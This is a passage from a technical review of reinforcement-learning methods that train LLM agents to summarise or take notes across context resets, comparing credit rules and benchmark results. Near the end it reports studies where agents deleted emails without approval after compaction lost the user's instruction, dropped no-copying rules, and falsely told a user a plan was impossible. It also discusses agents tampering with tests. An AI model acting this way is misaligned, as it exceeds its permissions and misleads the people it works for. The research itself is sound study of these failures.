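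These differences are modest. With the correction, the agent solved about seven more of the 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and the standard deviations between evaluation runs reached 2.4 points in the versions with a part removed. Li and colleagues repeated training of the full method with two random seeds and found similar performance, but report no repeats for the other versions.

The trained agent also became somewhat specialised in working with resets. It solved 66.4 percent of the SWE-bench problems with up to three summaries, but 61.8 percent in a single window of 160,000 tokens. An agent trained in a 160,000-token window without compaction solved 64.0 percent in the same setting.

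### Training the searches but not the summaries

In *ReSum*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to summarise a web search agent's history whenever the agent's 32,000-token window was nearly full. They fine-tuned this summariser on more than 9,000 summaries by a larger model, then left it unchanged during reinforcement learning.

Their training method, ReSum-GRPO, gives equal credit to the agent's reasoning and tool calls in every context. Like SUPO, it uses groups of eight attempts. The summary receives no credit because it is fixed input to the agent, like a search result. The loss averages over segments, so an episode with three segments counts three times as much as an episode with one. Lu and colleagues had found lower scores with a similar segment-based average in SUPO, but they had applied it to the advantage calculation.

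Under this rule, the agent can still learn to use an early context to help a later one, by collecting better material for the summariser. The summariser is instructed to leave out anything uncertain, so an agent that runs one more search to confirm a doubtful fact may get that fact into the summary, and it gains credit if the later context succeeds. But the summariser cannot learn from the reward which facts the later context needed. If it regularly drops a certain kind of clue, the agent can only learn to work around the omission.

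Wu and colleagues trained agents of three sizes on 1,000 questions and compared them with agents that were trained with GRPO in a single window and received the summariser only for testing. On BrowseComp, ReSum-GRPO raised accuracy from 8.5 to 9.2 percent with 3 billion parameters, from 8.5 to 12.3 percent with 7 billion, and from 15.0 to 18.3 percent with 30 billion. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, only the 7-billion-parameter model improved, from 37.2 to 42.4 percent.

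Practice with summaries thus helped on the harder searches, even though the summariser never changed. The agents could also make up to 60 tool calls per episode in this training, compared with 40 in the GRPO runs, so some of the gain may come from experience with longer searches.

### Training only the last context

In *Traverse*, Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026) trained a web-search agent that decides when to clear its context. To do so, it calls a tool named Seal Memory and fills in a form with fields for verified facts, dead ends, untried leads and the first step to take next. The harness then deletes the rest of the context. The agent first learned to use the tool by imitating a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then updated the agent only on the last segment of each episode.

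Ma and colleagues train only the last segment of each episode because equal credit has two problems. The first is noise. A successful episode may recover only after the last reset has removed misleading evidence, and equal credit then reinforces the earlier, misleading searches. A failed episode may contain excellent early searches and go wrong at the end, and equal credit then discourages the good searches. The second problem is that an episode with many resets supplies many training examples, so it can count for more than an episode with none. Training only the last segment gives each episode one example, containing the actions closest to the reward.

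The argument about noise is correct, but the rule also removes the signal. In the two-note example, the noisy updates to the first context still favor the good note on average, but if training skips that context, its update is always zero. Dropping the early terms of the policy gradient lowers the variance but adds a systematic error.

Ma and colleagues reply that the agent still learns implicitly to use its memory. A context that neither answers nor calls Seal Memory eventually runs out of room and becomes the last segment of a failed episode, and training penalizes it. Because the same weights control every context, learning to avoid this outcome could make the agent more likely to call Seal Memory in earlier contexts too.

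The system's rules allow only an indirect effect of this kind. An accepted Seal Memory call ends its segment, so the last segment never contains one, and the final reward never directly reinforces the call or the text of its note. The harness rejects a call if the form shows that the agent already has the answer, and the context then continues. A rejected call can therefore appear in the last segment, but the training rule makes its advantage negative there, which directly discourages such premature calls.

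Penalizing other actions can still make sealing more likely, since the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the agent continues searching with probability 0.6, seals its memory with probability 0.3 and answers with probability 0.1. If it continues and the update has an advantage of −1, the logit for continuing falls by 0.4, while the logits for sealing and answering rise by 0.3 and 0.1. After a success with an advantage of +1, these changes reverse and sealing becomes less likely.

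Whether the agent learns to seal more often therefore depends on where its successes and failures occur. Failures from running out of room happen near the context limit, where sealing would have helped. The harness reports the remaining tokens after every tool call, so the agent can learn that it needs to seal or answer when few remain. Ma and colleagues also penalize contexts that come close to the limit, and they vary the limit between questions so that the agent does not learn to seal at a fixed length. This plausibly teaches the agent when to seal.

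The case that training teaches the model what to write in its notes is much weaker. The model can learn to use the notes it receives in the last context better, and a better sense of which evidence matters might carry over to the notes it writes. But training never uses the results of notes to make good ones more likely than bad ones. Ma and colleagues describe useful notes written by the trained agent, but they don't compare them with notes from before reinforcement learning.

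The experiments do show that the rule can preserve a skill that agents lose under equal credit. They tested the agents on 185 BrowseComp questions and on WideSearch, where agents collect many facts into a table. The WideSearch score measures how many individual items are correct and complete.

| Training | BrowseComp subset | WideSearch items |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| All segments, equal weight per segment | 51.7 | 66.2 |
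| All segments, equal weight per episode | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| Last segment only | 65.2 | 71.1 |

When every segment had equal weight, the agent sealed its memory later and later until it almost stopped sealing, and more episodes ran out of room. Ma and colleagues call this "Seal Collapse". Dividing each segment's weight by the number of segments gave every episode the same total weight, but the agent then began to seal too early and too often, and it repeated its searches. Unequal weighting of episodes was therefore not the only problem. When the agent was trained on only the last segment, its use of Seal Memory stayed stable.

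These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, whose agents improved when training covered every context. One possible reason is that in SUPO and CompactionRL, the harness forces the agent to summarize when its context fills up, so noisy credit can make those summaries worse but cannot prevent them once the context is full. In Traverse, noisy credit can also change how often the agent clears its context. The Traverse agent had also already learned to write notes by imitation, so it could do well as long as reinforcement learning left that skill intact.

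### The credit rules compared

| Method | Tokens that receive updates | Weight on early text | What an early note can learn from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPO | Task work and summaries in every context | The same advantage as the final answer | Which notes tend to precede success, with all the noise from later work |
| CompactionRL | Task work and summaries in every context | An advantage based on the critic, multiplied by (γλ)^N for N trained tokens in later segments | The same lesson through smaller updates, if the critic is reasonably accurate |
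| ReSum-GRPO | Reasoning and tool calls in every context, but not summaries | The same advantage in every segment, with each segment counted equally | Nothing about writing, although early searches can learn to supply better material |
| Traverse | The agent's text in the last context only | Zero | Nothing directly, although shared weights may change when the agent seals its memory and what it writes |

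## Separate rewards for summaries and notes

A failed episode does not show which part of it went wrong. *HiMPO* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes two search agents that reach the same wrong answer. One accurately records false evidence from its search tool, while the other receives the right evidence but leaves a key fact out of its memory. Only the second agent's memory was faulty, yet an outcome reward gives both memories the same negative advantage.

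Averaged over enough episodes, the policy gradient still favors the better memory, and CompactionRL relies on this when it trains summaries on the final reward alone. Other methods give summaries their own reward, which can provide a clearer signal but can also teach the agent to pursue something other than success.

### The cold-start problem

The ambiguity is most harmful when the model initially writes poor summaries. If every attempt in a group fails after a reset, the group gives GRPO no learning signal. If only attempts that finish before the context fills up succeed, training teaches the agent to finish early instead of summarising better. *SuffiCE* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the difficulty of learning to summarise from such a start the cold-start problem.

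In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer questions about whole books while holding at most 20,000 tokens in context. The agent can save notes at any time, and only the notes survive a reset. Before training, about 6 percent of its episodes contained valid notes. When the team applied reinforcement learning directly, resets fell almost to zero within 20 training steps. When they first fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 episodes with notes added by a larger model, the agent kept using resets, and its final accuracy was 66.3 percent instead of 57.5 percent.

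Zhang and colleagues also add a bonus to an episode's total reward if its notes follow certain rules. Every context except the last must contain a note, and the episode must contain fewer than five notes. No note may open a context or directly follow another note, and no two notes may be more than 80 percent similar. Because the bonus is part of the total reward, it affects the credit assigned to every token, including those in searches. It does not depend on whether the notes helped, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss usefulness. They do not report a run without the bonus.

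Xue and colleagues found more mixed results. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, adding compaction to GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 82.9 to 77.1. On SciWorld, a set of science experiments carried out through text commands, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.5 with summaries trained on the outcome alone, 75.6 when an untrained copy of the model wrote the summaries, and 81.2 when the harness kept only the last turn. The model therefore learned something about summarising from the outcome reward, but its summaries worked only about as well as keeping the last turn.

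### Comparing actions before and after compaction

SuffiCE, the method that Xue and colleagues propose, rewards a summary if the agent would act the same way with the summary as with the full history. It works as follows:

1. When the context reaches a set length, the harness asks the model for a summary but does not use it yet.
2. The agent takes three more actions with its old context still in place.
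3. The harness deletes the old history. The new context contains the task, the summary, the latest observation from when the agent wrote it, and an exact copy of the three turns since then.
4. The training system calculates how likely the model was to take those three actions in the old context, and how likely it would have been to take them with the summary in place of the history.

The summary's reward is the difference between the two:

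R = log π(σ | H′) − log π(σ | H)

Here σ is the sequence of three turns, H is the old context and H′ is the compacted one. The system averages the log-probabilities of only the tokens the model wrote, first within each action and then across the three actions. If every token had a probability of 0.8 in the old context and 0.6 in the compacted one, the reward would be ln 0.6 − ln 0.8, or about −0.29.

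In one SciWorld task, the agent has to find a living thing and put it in a green box in the kitchen. By the time of the summary, it has picked up a pea plant in the greenhouse. With the full history, its next actions would probably take it back to the kitchen. A summary that omitted the plant would make those actions less likely and receive a lower reward, whether or not the agent eventually completed the task.

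Xue and colleagues derive the reward from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The probability of a stretch of interaction is the product of the model's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for the results. The environment's probabilities are the same under both contexts, so they cancel in the ratio of the two products. The expected log-ratio therefore equals the negative of the KL divergence. It is zero when the summary leaves the agent's behavior unchanged and negative otherwise. The match is only approximate because the proof uses sums of log-probabilities, while the actual reward uses averages.

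A summary that copied the whole history would score about zero, the best possible average. To prevent this, SuffiCE adds a length penalty, which is zero up to 512 tokens and then falls linearly to −1 at 1,024 tokens.

The system normalizes both rewards across all the summaries in a group and adds them, with equal weight, to the outcome advantage on the summary's tokens. The agent's other actions receive only the outcome advantage. Summaries can therefore have different advantages even when every attempt in the group fails, which lets training get past the cold start.

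The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and average scores on the other two benchmarks. Xue and colleagues adapted the methods in the second and third rows from earlier ones.

| Training | 4B, ALFWorld | 4B, WebShop | 4B, SciWorld | 7B, ALFWorld | 7B, WebShop | 7B, SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without compaction | 78.1 | 82.9 | 65.5 | 90.7 | 84.0 | 74.9 |
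| SUPO, adapted | 81.0 | 77.1 | 72.8 | 94.3 | 86.4 | 81.5 |
| CompactionRL, adapted | 79.3 | 78.4 | 75.8 | 95.7 | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| SuffiCE | 87.6 | 84.4 | 79.6 | 97.1 | 89.0 | 85.1 |

SuffiCE scored highest in every column, and each training step took only 5.7 percent longer than with the adapted SUPO. Further tests on SciWorld with the 7B model suggest that the new reward caused the gain. When the team kept the delayed compaction but removed the reward for matching actions, the score fell from 85.1 to 80.7, about the same as with SUPO. Without the length penalty, it fell to 80.1. Comparing one action instead of three gave 80.6, and comparing five gave 84.2.

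SuffiCE's summaries also kept more of the exact wording that the agent needed. They contained 77 percent of the three-word sequences that later actions reused from the deleted text, compared with 9 percent for summaries trained on the outcome alone. This measure is close to what the reward trains directly, since actions in SciWorld are exact commands.

Better summaries cannot be the whole explanation on every benchmark. The 4B agent trained with SuffiCE finished 88 percent of its test episodes on WebShop without any compaction taking effect, so few WebShop episodes depended on a summary. The delay contributes to this, because an episode that ends within the three extra turns never uses its summary. None of the trained SuffiCE agents averaged more than one compaction per episode, so the experiments provide little evidence about tasks with long chains of resets.

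### Scoring a memory against the correct answer

In HiMPO, Yan and colleagues use the correct answer to judge each memory. Their search agents rewrite a short memory at every step, with the question, the old memory, and the latest tool call and its result as context.

The main signal is local counterfactual utility, which measures how much the new memory helps the model produce the correct answer:

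Δ = S(new memory) − S(old memory)

S is the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens. Only the memory differs between the two terms. If the average is −2.0 with the old memory and −1.2 with the new one, the utility is +0.8. The system then normalizes the utility against other attempts at the same question and step.

An agent that accurately records false evidence gets a utility near zero, because the tool result is in the context with either memory. For the same reason, recording or omitting a correct new fact may have little effect on the utility. An agent that drops a key fact from its old memory, however, gets a negative utility. The utility is therefore a better test of whether the agent preserves old facts than of whether it records new ones.

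The other signal is hindsight relevance. The system adds the correct answer to the context and calculates how likely the model would then have been to write the same memory, compared with the other memories in the group. Hindsight relevance only scales the credit or blame that a memory gets from its utility. A useful memory keeps more credit if it was relatively likely in hindsight, and a harmful memory keeps more blame if it was relatively unlikely. When the two signals disagree, the system reduces the credit or blame but does not remove it.

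The memory's tokens receive this result in addition to the ordinary outcome advantage. Because an early note may become useful only once later evidence arrives, HiMPO can also pass part of each memory's credit back to the memory before it, separately from the final reward.

On Local Wiki Search, where one task combines several questions, HiMPO achieved an average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answers) of 40.2, compared with 34.0 for SUPO. In separate tests of a 7B model on three question-answering tasks, the full method had an exact-match rate of 49.8 percent. Removing both the backward credit and a rule that protects memories in successful episodes from extra blame lowered this to 48.1. Also removing hindsight relevance lowered it to 47.3. Training on the outcome alone gave 43.1, so the utility signal accounted for most of the gain.

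Yan and colleagues also checked whether the credit matched the memories' actual effects. In 250 episodes, they replaced individual memories with the preceding version. Replacing the memory with the most credit lowered the F1 score (which ranges from 0 to 1) by 0.030, compared with 0.011 for a random memory and 0.003 for the one with the least credit. Memories with more credit therefore tended to have larger effects, but the correlation was only 0.16, so credit doesn't reliably predict the effect of any single memory.

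HiMPO needs to know the correct answer in advance. This is simple for a question with a short answer but difficult for a coding task, where many programs would be acceptable. Yan and colleagues tested only search and question answering.

*TAMTRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method for documents that a model reads in chunks, updating its memory after each one. A second copy of the model sees only the passages that the dataset marks as relevant. The method scores each memory by how likely this copy would have been to write it, rescales the score to between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by the outcome reward. Memories in successful episodes can therefore receive different rewards, but every memory in a failed episode receives zero, even if it was good.

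### Using summaries to credit earlier actions

*Self-Credit* reverses the direction of credit by using summaries to change the credit given to the turns they cite during training. The agent ends each summary by citing the turns it considers decisive, usually two to five.

The system normally multiplies the advantage of a cited turn in a successful episode by 1.5. It also looks for similar turns in the other attempts at the same question, such as searches that returned mostly the same documents. If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite such a turn, the multiplier rises to 2.5. If any failed attempt cites one too, the multiplier drops to 1. In a failed episode, if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite a turn, its penalty is up to 1.5 times the usual size, but the extra penalty shrinks to zero during training.

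The agent's judgment of which turns mattered was useful only after the system had checked it against the results of other attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-8B reached 40.6 percent accuracy with the full method and 32.1 percent with SUPO. When the agent's citations alone determined the extra credit, accuracy fell to 28.9 percent, below SUPO. The test had just 83 questions, but the figures for the full method and SUPO are averages over three runs.

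The method does less to improve credit assignment for summaries. It treats every summary in a successful episode as cited, so each gets the 1.5 multiplier, and it excludes summaries from the comparison between attempts. A summary that omitted a crucial fact still gets extra credit if the agent recovers and the episode succeeds. After a failure, an accurate summary gets the same blame as the rest of the episode.

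### Does a self-written context break the theory?

*FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) argues that treating summaries as ordinary actions is a mistake. A summary becomes part of what the agent later observes, so each update to the model also changes its future observations. According to the paper, this violates reinforcement learning's assumption that observations come from a fixed distribution independent of the policy, so the policy gradient is no longer guaranteed to be correct on average.

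The policy-gradient theorem allows an agent's observations to depend on its policy. A search agent's queries determine which documents it reads next, so this dependence exists even without summaries. If it broke the theorem, the theorem would fail for almost every agent. Lu and colleagues' derivation already covers resets, provided they follow a fixed rule. Wang and colleagues similarly treat memory as part of the state and writing a new memory as an action.

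A narrower problem does arise when algorithms such as GRPO make several updates with episodes from a slightly older version of the model, as they often do. They correct for changes in the probability of each token, but not for changes in how often the agent would reach each context. This correction is approximate for all agents, and summaries could increase the error, because a small change in how the model summarises can alter everything it reads in the later context. Limiting the size of updates and collecting new episodes more often both reduce the error.

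To stabilize training, Shao and colleagues add a consistency loss, which penalizes the model when its predictions from the compressed context differ from its predictions from the full history. Training remained stable with this loss but collapsed at step 173 without it, after the model had begun to produce long, repetitive text. This is evidence that the loss helps, but not that self-written observations caused the collapse, because such a penalty might stabilize training for other reasons. With the loss, the F1 score rose from 34.9 to 38.5 on one question-answering test but fell from 33.3 to 32.9 on another.

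FoldAct also calculates separate losses for summary tokens and action tokens. Shao and colleagues argue that if summaries make up 10 percent of the tokens, they receive only 10 percent of the training signal, despite their importance. Separate losses can give summaries more weight, but they do not distinguish good summaries from bad ones. The added weight may even do harm, since CompactionRL lost almost all of its benefit when its tokens no longer had equal weight.

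The summary loss uses its own rewards. A summary receives −0.2 if the agent wrote it when there was no information to summarize, and +0.2 if the agent used it and the task succeeded. The penalty doesn't depend on the task's outcome, but it covers only one kind of error. For any summary that the agent used, the bonus is just the outcome reward of 1 or 0 multiplied by 0.2. If the algorithm normalizes advantages within a group, as GRPO does, the factor of 0.2 disappears too.

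The bonus is therefore ambiguous in the same way as the outcome reward. Shao and colleagues do not report a test without the summary rewards, so their results do not show whether these rewards helped.

### Rewarding success or continuity

An outcome reward favors any summary that makes the agent more likely to succeed in the later context, while SuffiCE's added reward favors a summary that leads the agent to act there as it would have in the earlier context. The two rewards can therefore rank the same two summaries in opposite orders. Xue and colleagues do not work through this difference, but it follows from their formula.

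Suppose a coding agent has spent its first context on the wrong file. With its full history, it would stay with that file with probability 0.9 and switch to the right one with probability 0.1. It succeeds 20 percent of the time if it stays and 70 percent if it switches. A faithful summary preserves the probabilities of staying and switching. A corrective summary leaves out the misleading evidence, which lowers the probability of staying to 0.3. For simplicity, suppose also that the choice of file is the only action SuffiCE compares and that the summary affects later choices in the same way.

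| Summary | Chance of staying with the wrong file | Chance of success | Average reward for continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Corrective | 0.3 | 0.55 | −0.79 |

The corrective summary more than doubles the chance of success but earns a lower continuity reward. In a large group with equal numbers of both summaries, the corrective one would have an average advantage of about +0.31 from the outcome and −0.53 from continuity. SuffiCE adds these with equal weights, so training would favor the faithful summary, even though it leads to fewer successes.

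Real cases may rarely be this unfavorable. The full history contains more information than the summary, so the agent will often make better decisions with it, and imitating those decisions is then a good goal. The outcome reward also continues to train the agent's actions. As the agent gets better at noticing that it has the wrong file, a faithful summary will preserve that improvement. SuffiCE scored higher on the three benchmarks, which suggests that the benefit of a clearer signal outweighed any such conflict there.

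But continuity preserves bad tendencies as well as good ones. Xue and colleagues warn that their reward does not remove biases or "unsafe tendencies" already in the model. If an agent was about to tamper with a test instead of fixing the code, the continuity reward would favor a summary that left it just as likely to tamper. An outcome reward would favor that summary only if tampering raised the score.

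An outcome reward does not directly reward accuracy either. If the agent tends to waste time rechecking a finding in a later context, a summary that overstates the finding's certainty could raise the chance of success. The outcome reward would then reinforce the overstatement. SuffiCE's reward would discourage it if the agent, with its full history, would have checked the finding within the next three actions.

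The limit of three actions affects whether agents learn to save information for later contexts. Xue and colleagues' proof assumes that once those three turns are in the context, the agent will act the same way with the summary as with the full history. This cannot hold if the summary omits a password that the agent needs 20 turns later. The harness also copies the three turns into the new context, so SuffiCE tests the summary on decisions the agent no longer has to make there. Only the outcome reward can credit the summary for including the password.

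## What trained agents write for their later contexts

The evidence on what agents write for their later contexts comes from systems trained in very different ways. CompactionRL, Composer and CAMG-RL (an agent that keeps its notes in ordinary files) were trained across context resets, so the final reward could change their notes. A fourth model learned to write notes for a separate reader, without any resets. Most of the evidence on lost instructions and abandoned plans comes from experiments that did not train summary writing.

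### Longer summaries in CompactionRL

Li and colleagues tracked the length of GLM-4.5-Air's summaries during training. The summaries became longer and more detailed when the summary tokens were trained on the final reward, and shorter when those tokens were left out of training. The model uses the same weights to code and to write summaries, so training on the coding alone still changed the summaries. Li and colleagues conclude that direct training taught the agent to keep details it would need later, instead of only recording general progress.

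The summaries may have grown partly because the model wrote more in general, for reasons unrelated to later contexts. The agent's reasoning per turn also grew under the full method and shrank when training left out the summary tokens.

Li and colleagues therefore also had Claude Opus 5 score the quality of summaries from 79 SWE-bench Verified tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. The comparison agent had trained in a single context and used compaction only in testing.

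| What the judge scored | Trained without compaction | CompactionRL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the task's requirements | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Accuracy about the current state of the work | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| Record of failures and rejected approaches | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Correctness of the next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Usefulness for continuing | 3.05 | 3.15 |
| Average | 3.30 | 3.52 |

The average difference of 0.22 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.42, so the improvement is probably real but may be very small. The clearest change was in the share of low scores, those between 0 and 2, which fell from 22.2 to 11.9 percent. The record of failures, which Anthropic ranks as the most important part of a progress file, barely improved.

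The comparison agent had never practised working from summaries, so these scores do not isolate the effect of training the summary tokens. The judge also read the work that followed each summary. The judge was told to use that work only for the usefulness score, but seeing a failure could still have influenced the other scores.

Li and colleagues found three recurring errors in the weaker summaries. Some recorded that a test had failed but gave the wrong cause. Some presented a temporary debugging change as the final solution. Others declared the task complete because the tests passed, although the code still violated an explicit requirement. In one case, the comparison agent's summary described an old database failure as the current state, even though a later test run had succeeded. In the next context, the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed, and it failed the task. CompactionRL's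 summary of the same task explained which attempts to write a file had failed and how they had corrupted the source code. In the next context, that agent repaired the file and finished the task.

The trained agent's behavior also suggests that its summaries were useful. It made fewer tool calls than the version with untrained summary tokens, presumably because it repeated less of its earlier exploration. When the harness stopped copying the two most recent turns into the new context, success fell only from 66.4 to 66.0 percent, so the summary alone contained nearly everything the agent needed to continue.

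In the experiment that changed only the summariser, GLM-4.7-Flash, without training, solved 50.5 percent of the problems with its own summaries and 55.5 percent with those of the best summariser, Qwen3.5-27B. CompactionRL training raised its score with its own summaries to 56.0 percent, but most of that gain came from training on the task work alone.

### Shorter summaries in Composer

Cassano and Rush compared Composer's summaries with those from a carefully tuned prompt on a set of hard software engineering tasks. The tuned prompt ran to thousands of tokens, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and its summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer received little more than a request to summarise, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. Composer's summaries halved the error from compaction compared with the tuned prompt's, whether compaction began at 40,000 or 80,000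 tokens.

Cassano and Rush do not define this error, but it is presumably the drop in score that compaction causes. If an agent scored 60 without compaction and 50 with the tuned prompt, halving the error would raise the 50 to 55. They also do not compare Composer with an earlier version of itself, so the result reflects both training and a different prompt.

In CompactionRL, Li and colleagues found that summaries grew longer during training under a fixed prompt. For Composer, Cassano and Rush compared the trained model's summaries with the output of a baseline method and found them a fifth as long. Composer's summaries could also have grown during training, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

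Several differences between the systems could also affect length:

- Li and colleagues' prompt requests nine kinds of content and tells the model to preserve exact commands and error messages when they matter. Composer's prompt has no such list.
- Composer's harness carries over the plan and the remaining tasks separately, so the summary does not have to repeat them.
- CompactionRL's reward depends only on whether the task succeeds. Cursor also rewards Composer 2 for succinctness, which would favor shorter summaries if it applies to them.

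Both systems indirectly penalize long summaries because they take up room in the next context. With a 40,000-token trigger, a 5,000-token summary fills an eighth of the space before the trigger, and a 1,000-token summary fills a fortieth. It is unclear from the two reports which of these differences explains the summary lengths.

Shortening a summary can make it less useful. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), a summariser trained only on a length penalty wrote summaries with a median length of 139 tokens, but accuracy fell by 11.2 points. If Composer's short summaries work as well as Cassano and Rush report, the model must have learned which details to leave out.

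### Notes in ordinary files

An agent with memory files has to decide what to save and when to read it again. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, trained such an agent, CAMG-RL, on linked purchases in a simulated shop, software repairs, research questions and the development of machine-learning models. The agent has a command line and a workspace that lasts for the whole episode. Before each reset, it has to update CONTINUATION.md, a file of limited length. It can also keep any other files.

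The reward depends only on the task. A critic helps estimate one advantage for each of the agent's responses, and training applies that advantage to every token in the response, including text the agent writes to a file.

In one episode, the agent had to fix how Scrapy, a program for collecting web pages, logs responses. It reproduced the bug and added a missing method. Before the reset, it saved a file with its objective, the evidence so far, the status of the tests and the next step. In the next context, it read the file, checked the fix and submitted it, and the hidden tests passed.

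Luo and colleagues also counted the episodes in which the agent saved information beyond the required update to CONTINUATION.md, then retrieved and used it. The share of such episodes rose from 8.0 percent in the first quarter of training to 20.9 percent in the last.

A comparison agent trained with six dedicated memory tools tried to use them in only 53 of 261,941 responses and never completed a chain. Before training, the model assigned much higher probabilities to file commands than to calls to these tools. This probably explains the difference, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the agent sometimes tries.

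The table shows average success on 512 test tasks, divided equally among the four kinds. All the agents started from the same 4-billion-parameter model.

| Agent | Average success |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 17.4% |
| CAMG-RL, memory responses not trained | 21.1% |
| CAMG-RL, trained and tested with only CONTINUATION.md | 41.8% |
| CompactionRL | 48.0% |
| CAMG-RL | 54.4% |

Leaving memory responses out of training removed almost all of CAMG-RL's benefit, whereas CompactionRL's agents improved on SWE-bench Verified even without training on their summaries. A likely reason for the difference is that CompactionRL's harness requests each summary and places it in the next context automatically. The CAMG-RL agent has to write a useful file and then open it, and if it fails at either step, the later context gets no useful information from memory.

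To test whether the notes' contents mattered, Luo and colleagues altered the files at the first reset. Blanking them lowered average success by 14.1 points, and replacing them with notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5. The largest drop was in the shop, where later purchases depend on the customer's requirements and earlier choices. These drops are strong evidence that the trained agent relied on its notes, but they do not show how training changed what it wrote.

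### Notes for another model

Applied Compute's *Neural Cheat Sheets* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how a reward changes the style of notes, although it involves no context resets. The company trained a 4-billion-parameter model to condense short stories, research papers and patient records into notes as short as a twentieth of the original length. A second model with fixed weights then answered multiple-choice questions about the original document using only the notes. The main reward depended on how many answers were correct, with a penalty for length.

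The resulting notes are denser than ordinary summaries and sometimes include conclusions that the reader would otherwise have to work out. Notes on a story called "Lost in Translation" list the theme, plot and setting in clipped phrases, then explain what the title refers to. Notes on a patient with a heart defect begin "HLHS with hypertension, TGA, DKS, PDA, VCI, Glenn; status post-Fontan". These are mostly standard abbreviations and names of operations, which a heart specialist could probably follow but most other people could not.

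Writing style seems to depend on how strongly training penalizes length. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes a model trained to condense text for a job-search system. The model adopted a terse, note-like style only when the length penalty had a high weight.

Notes can be easy to read and still be bad, and a person reading them could miss the problem. Applied Compute first rewarded its model for writing notes that made the original document more predictable, and one version learned to copy the first 256 tokens of a patient's record. A later reward was based on the probability of the correct answer. The model then added vivid details that made the reader more confident in answers it already had right, but accuracy did not improve.

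The fixed reader also limits how strange the notes can become, because it cannot learn a new code. In Composer and CompactionRL, by contrast, the same model writes and reads the summaries, and training changes both skills together, so a private shorthand could in principle develop. Li and colleagues also used no penalty for moving away from the model's original language. Even so, their summaries became more detailed, and the summary from Composer's Doom task is in ordinary technical English. That summary condensed the agent's work about a hundredfold, compared with twentyfold at most for Applied Compute's notes, so heavy compression need not make notes unreadable. However, agents can often shorten their history by dropping old tool output, so a direct penalty on length might still make their notes less readable.

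### Instructions lost in compaction

Readable notes let a person check what the agent wrote, but not what it left out. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied side constraints, which are instructions about how to do a task, such as asking for approval first. They did not train their agents or summarisers across resets.

In one experiment, an agent reviewed an email inbox and suggested messages to delete. The user told it, "don't act until I tell you to." When the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the agent's model, gpt-oss-120b, summarised it. The agent then received a message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before the context was summarised, but in 30 of them it deleted email without approval afterwards.

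The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 (37 percent) where the summary dropped it. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, using the same summaries and inboxes, unauthorized deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. The missing instruction was therefore an important cause, but not the only one. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

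CONPACT, a larger follow-up set of tests, covers chat, tool use and long research tasks. The tests insert 15 side constraints into long conversations and check whether each one survives compaction. On average, only 17 percent did. Instructions about how to reach an answer were the most likely to disappear. When histories were 10,000 tokens long instead of 100,000, retention reached about 90 percent on the tool-use tasks.

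Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software requests, and no summariser kept more than 28.6 percent of them. The losses were therefore not limited to inserted constraints, which may look irrelevant to the surrounding conversation and so be easier to drop.

The losses also occur in stronger commercial models. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The prompt prohibited copying the original, using the internet or submitting work derived from the original. After a reset, the harness kept only the summary and its own standard instructions, so these rules survived only if the agent repeated them in the summary.

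The summarisation prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Once a summary omitted a rule, nothing in the next context could restore it. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6.2 percent of users' instructions about what to build, but 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that models write down what they need to continue the task, and that an agent can continue without knowing its restrictions. An agent can also often work out from its files what to build, while a restriction may exist only in the conversation.

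In the program-rebuilding tasks, agents rarely broke a rule after a summary dropped it. They did so before the next compaction in 0.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent when the summary kept the rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule, 10 did so before any compaction. The inbox experiment is stronger evidence that losing an instruction causes harm, because the prompt to continue led directly to a situation where the missing instruction mattered.

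These were finished commercial models, and the study has no matching versions trained without resets, so it cannot show whether training across resets made the losses better or worse.

### Decisions lost in compaction

A summary can keep the goal but lose a decision about how to reach it. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) examined one such case in detail, again without training the agent.

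A user of Pi, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, wanted to copy text from it without stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, found that an add-on could intercept Pi's copy function and decided to build one. Its context filled up before it had written any code for the add-on, and the harness compacted the context. The agent then built a workaround and told the user that its original plan was impossible.

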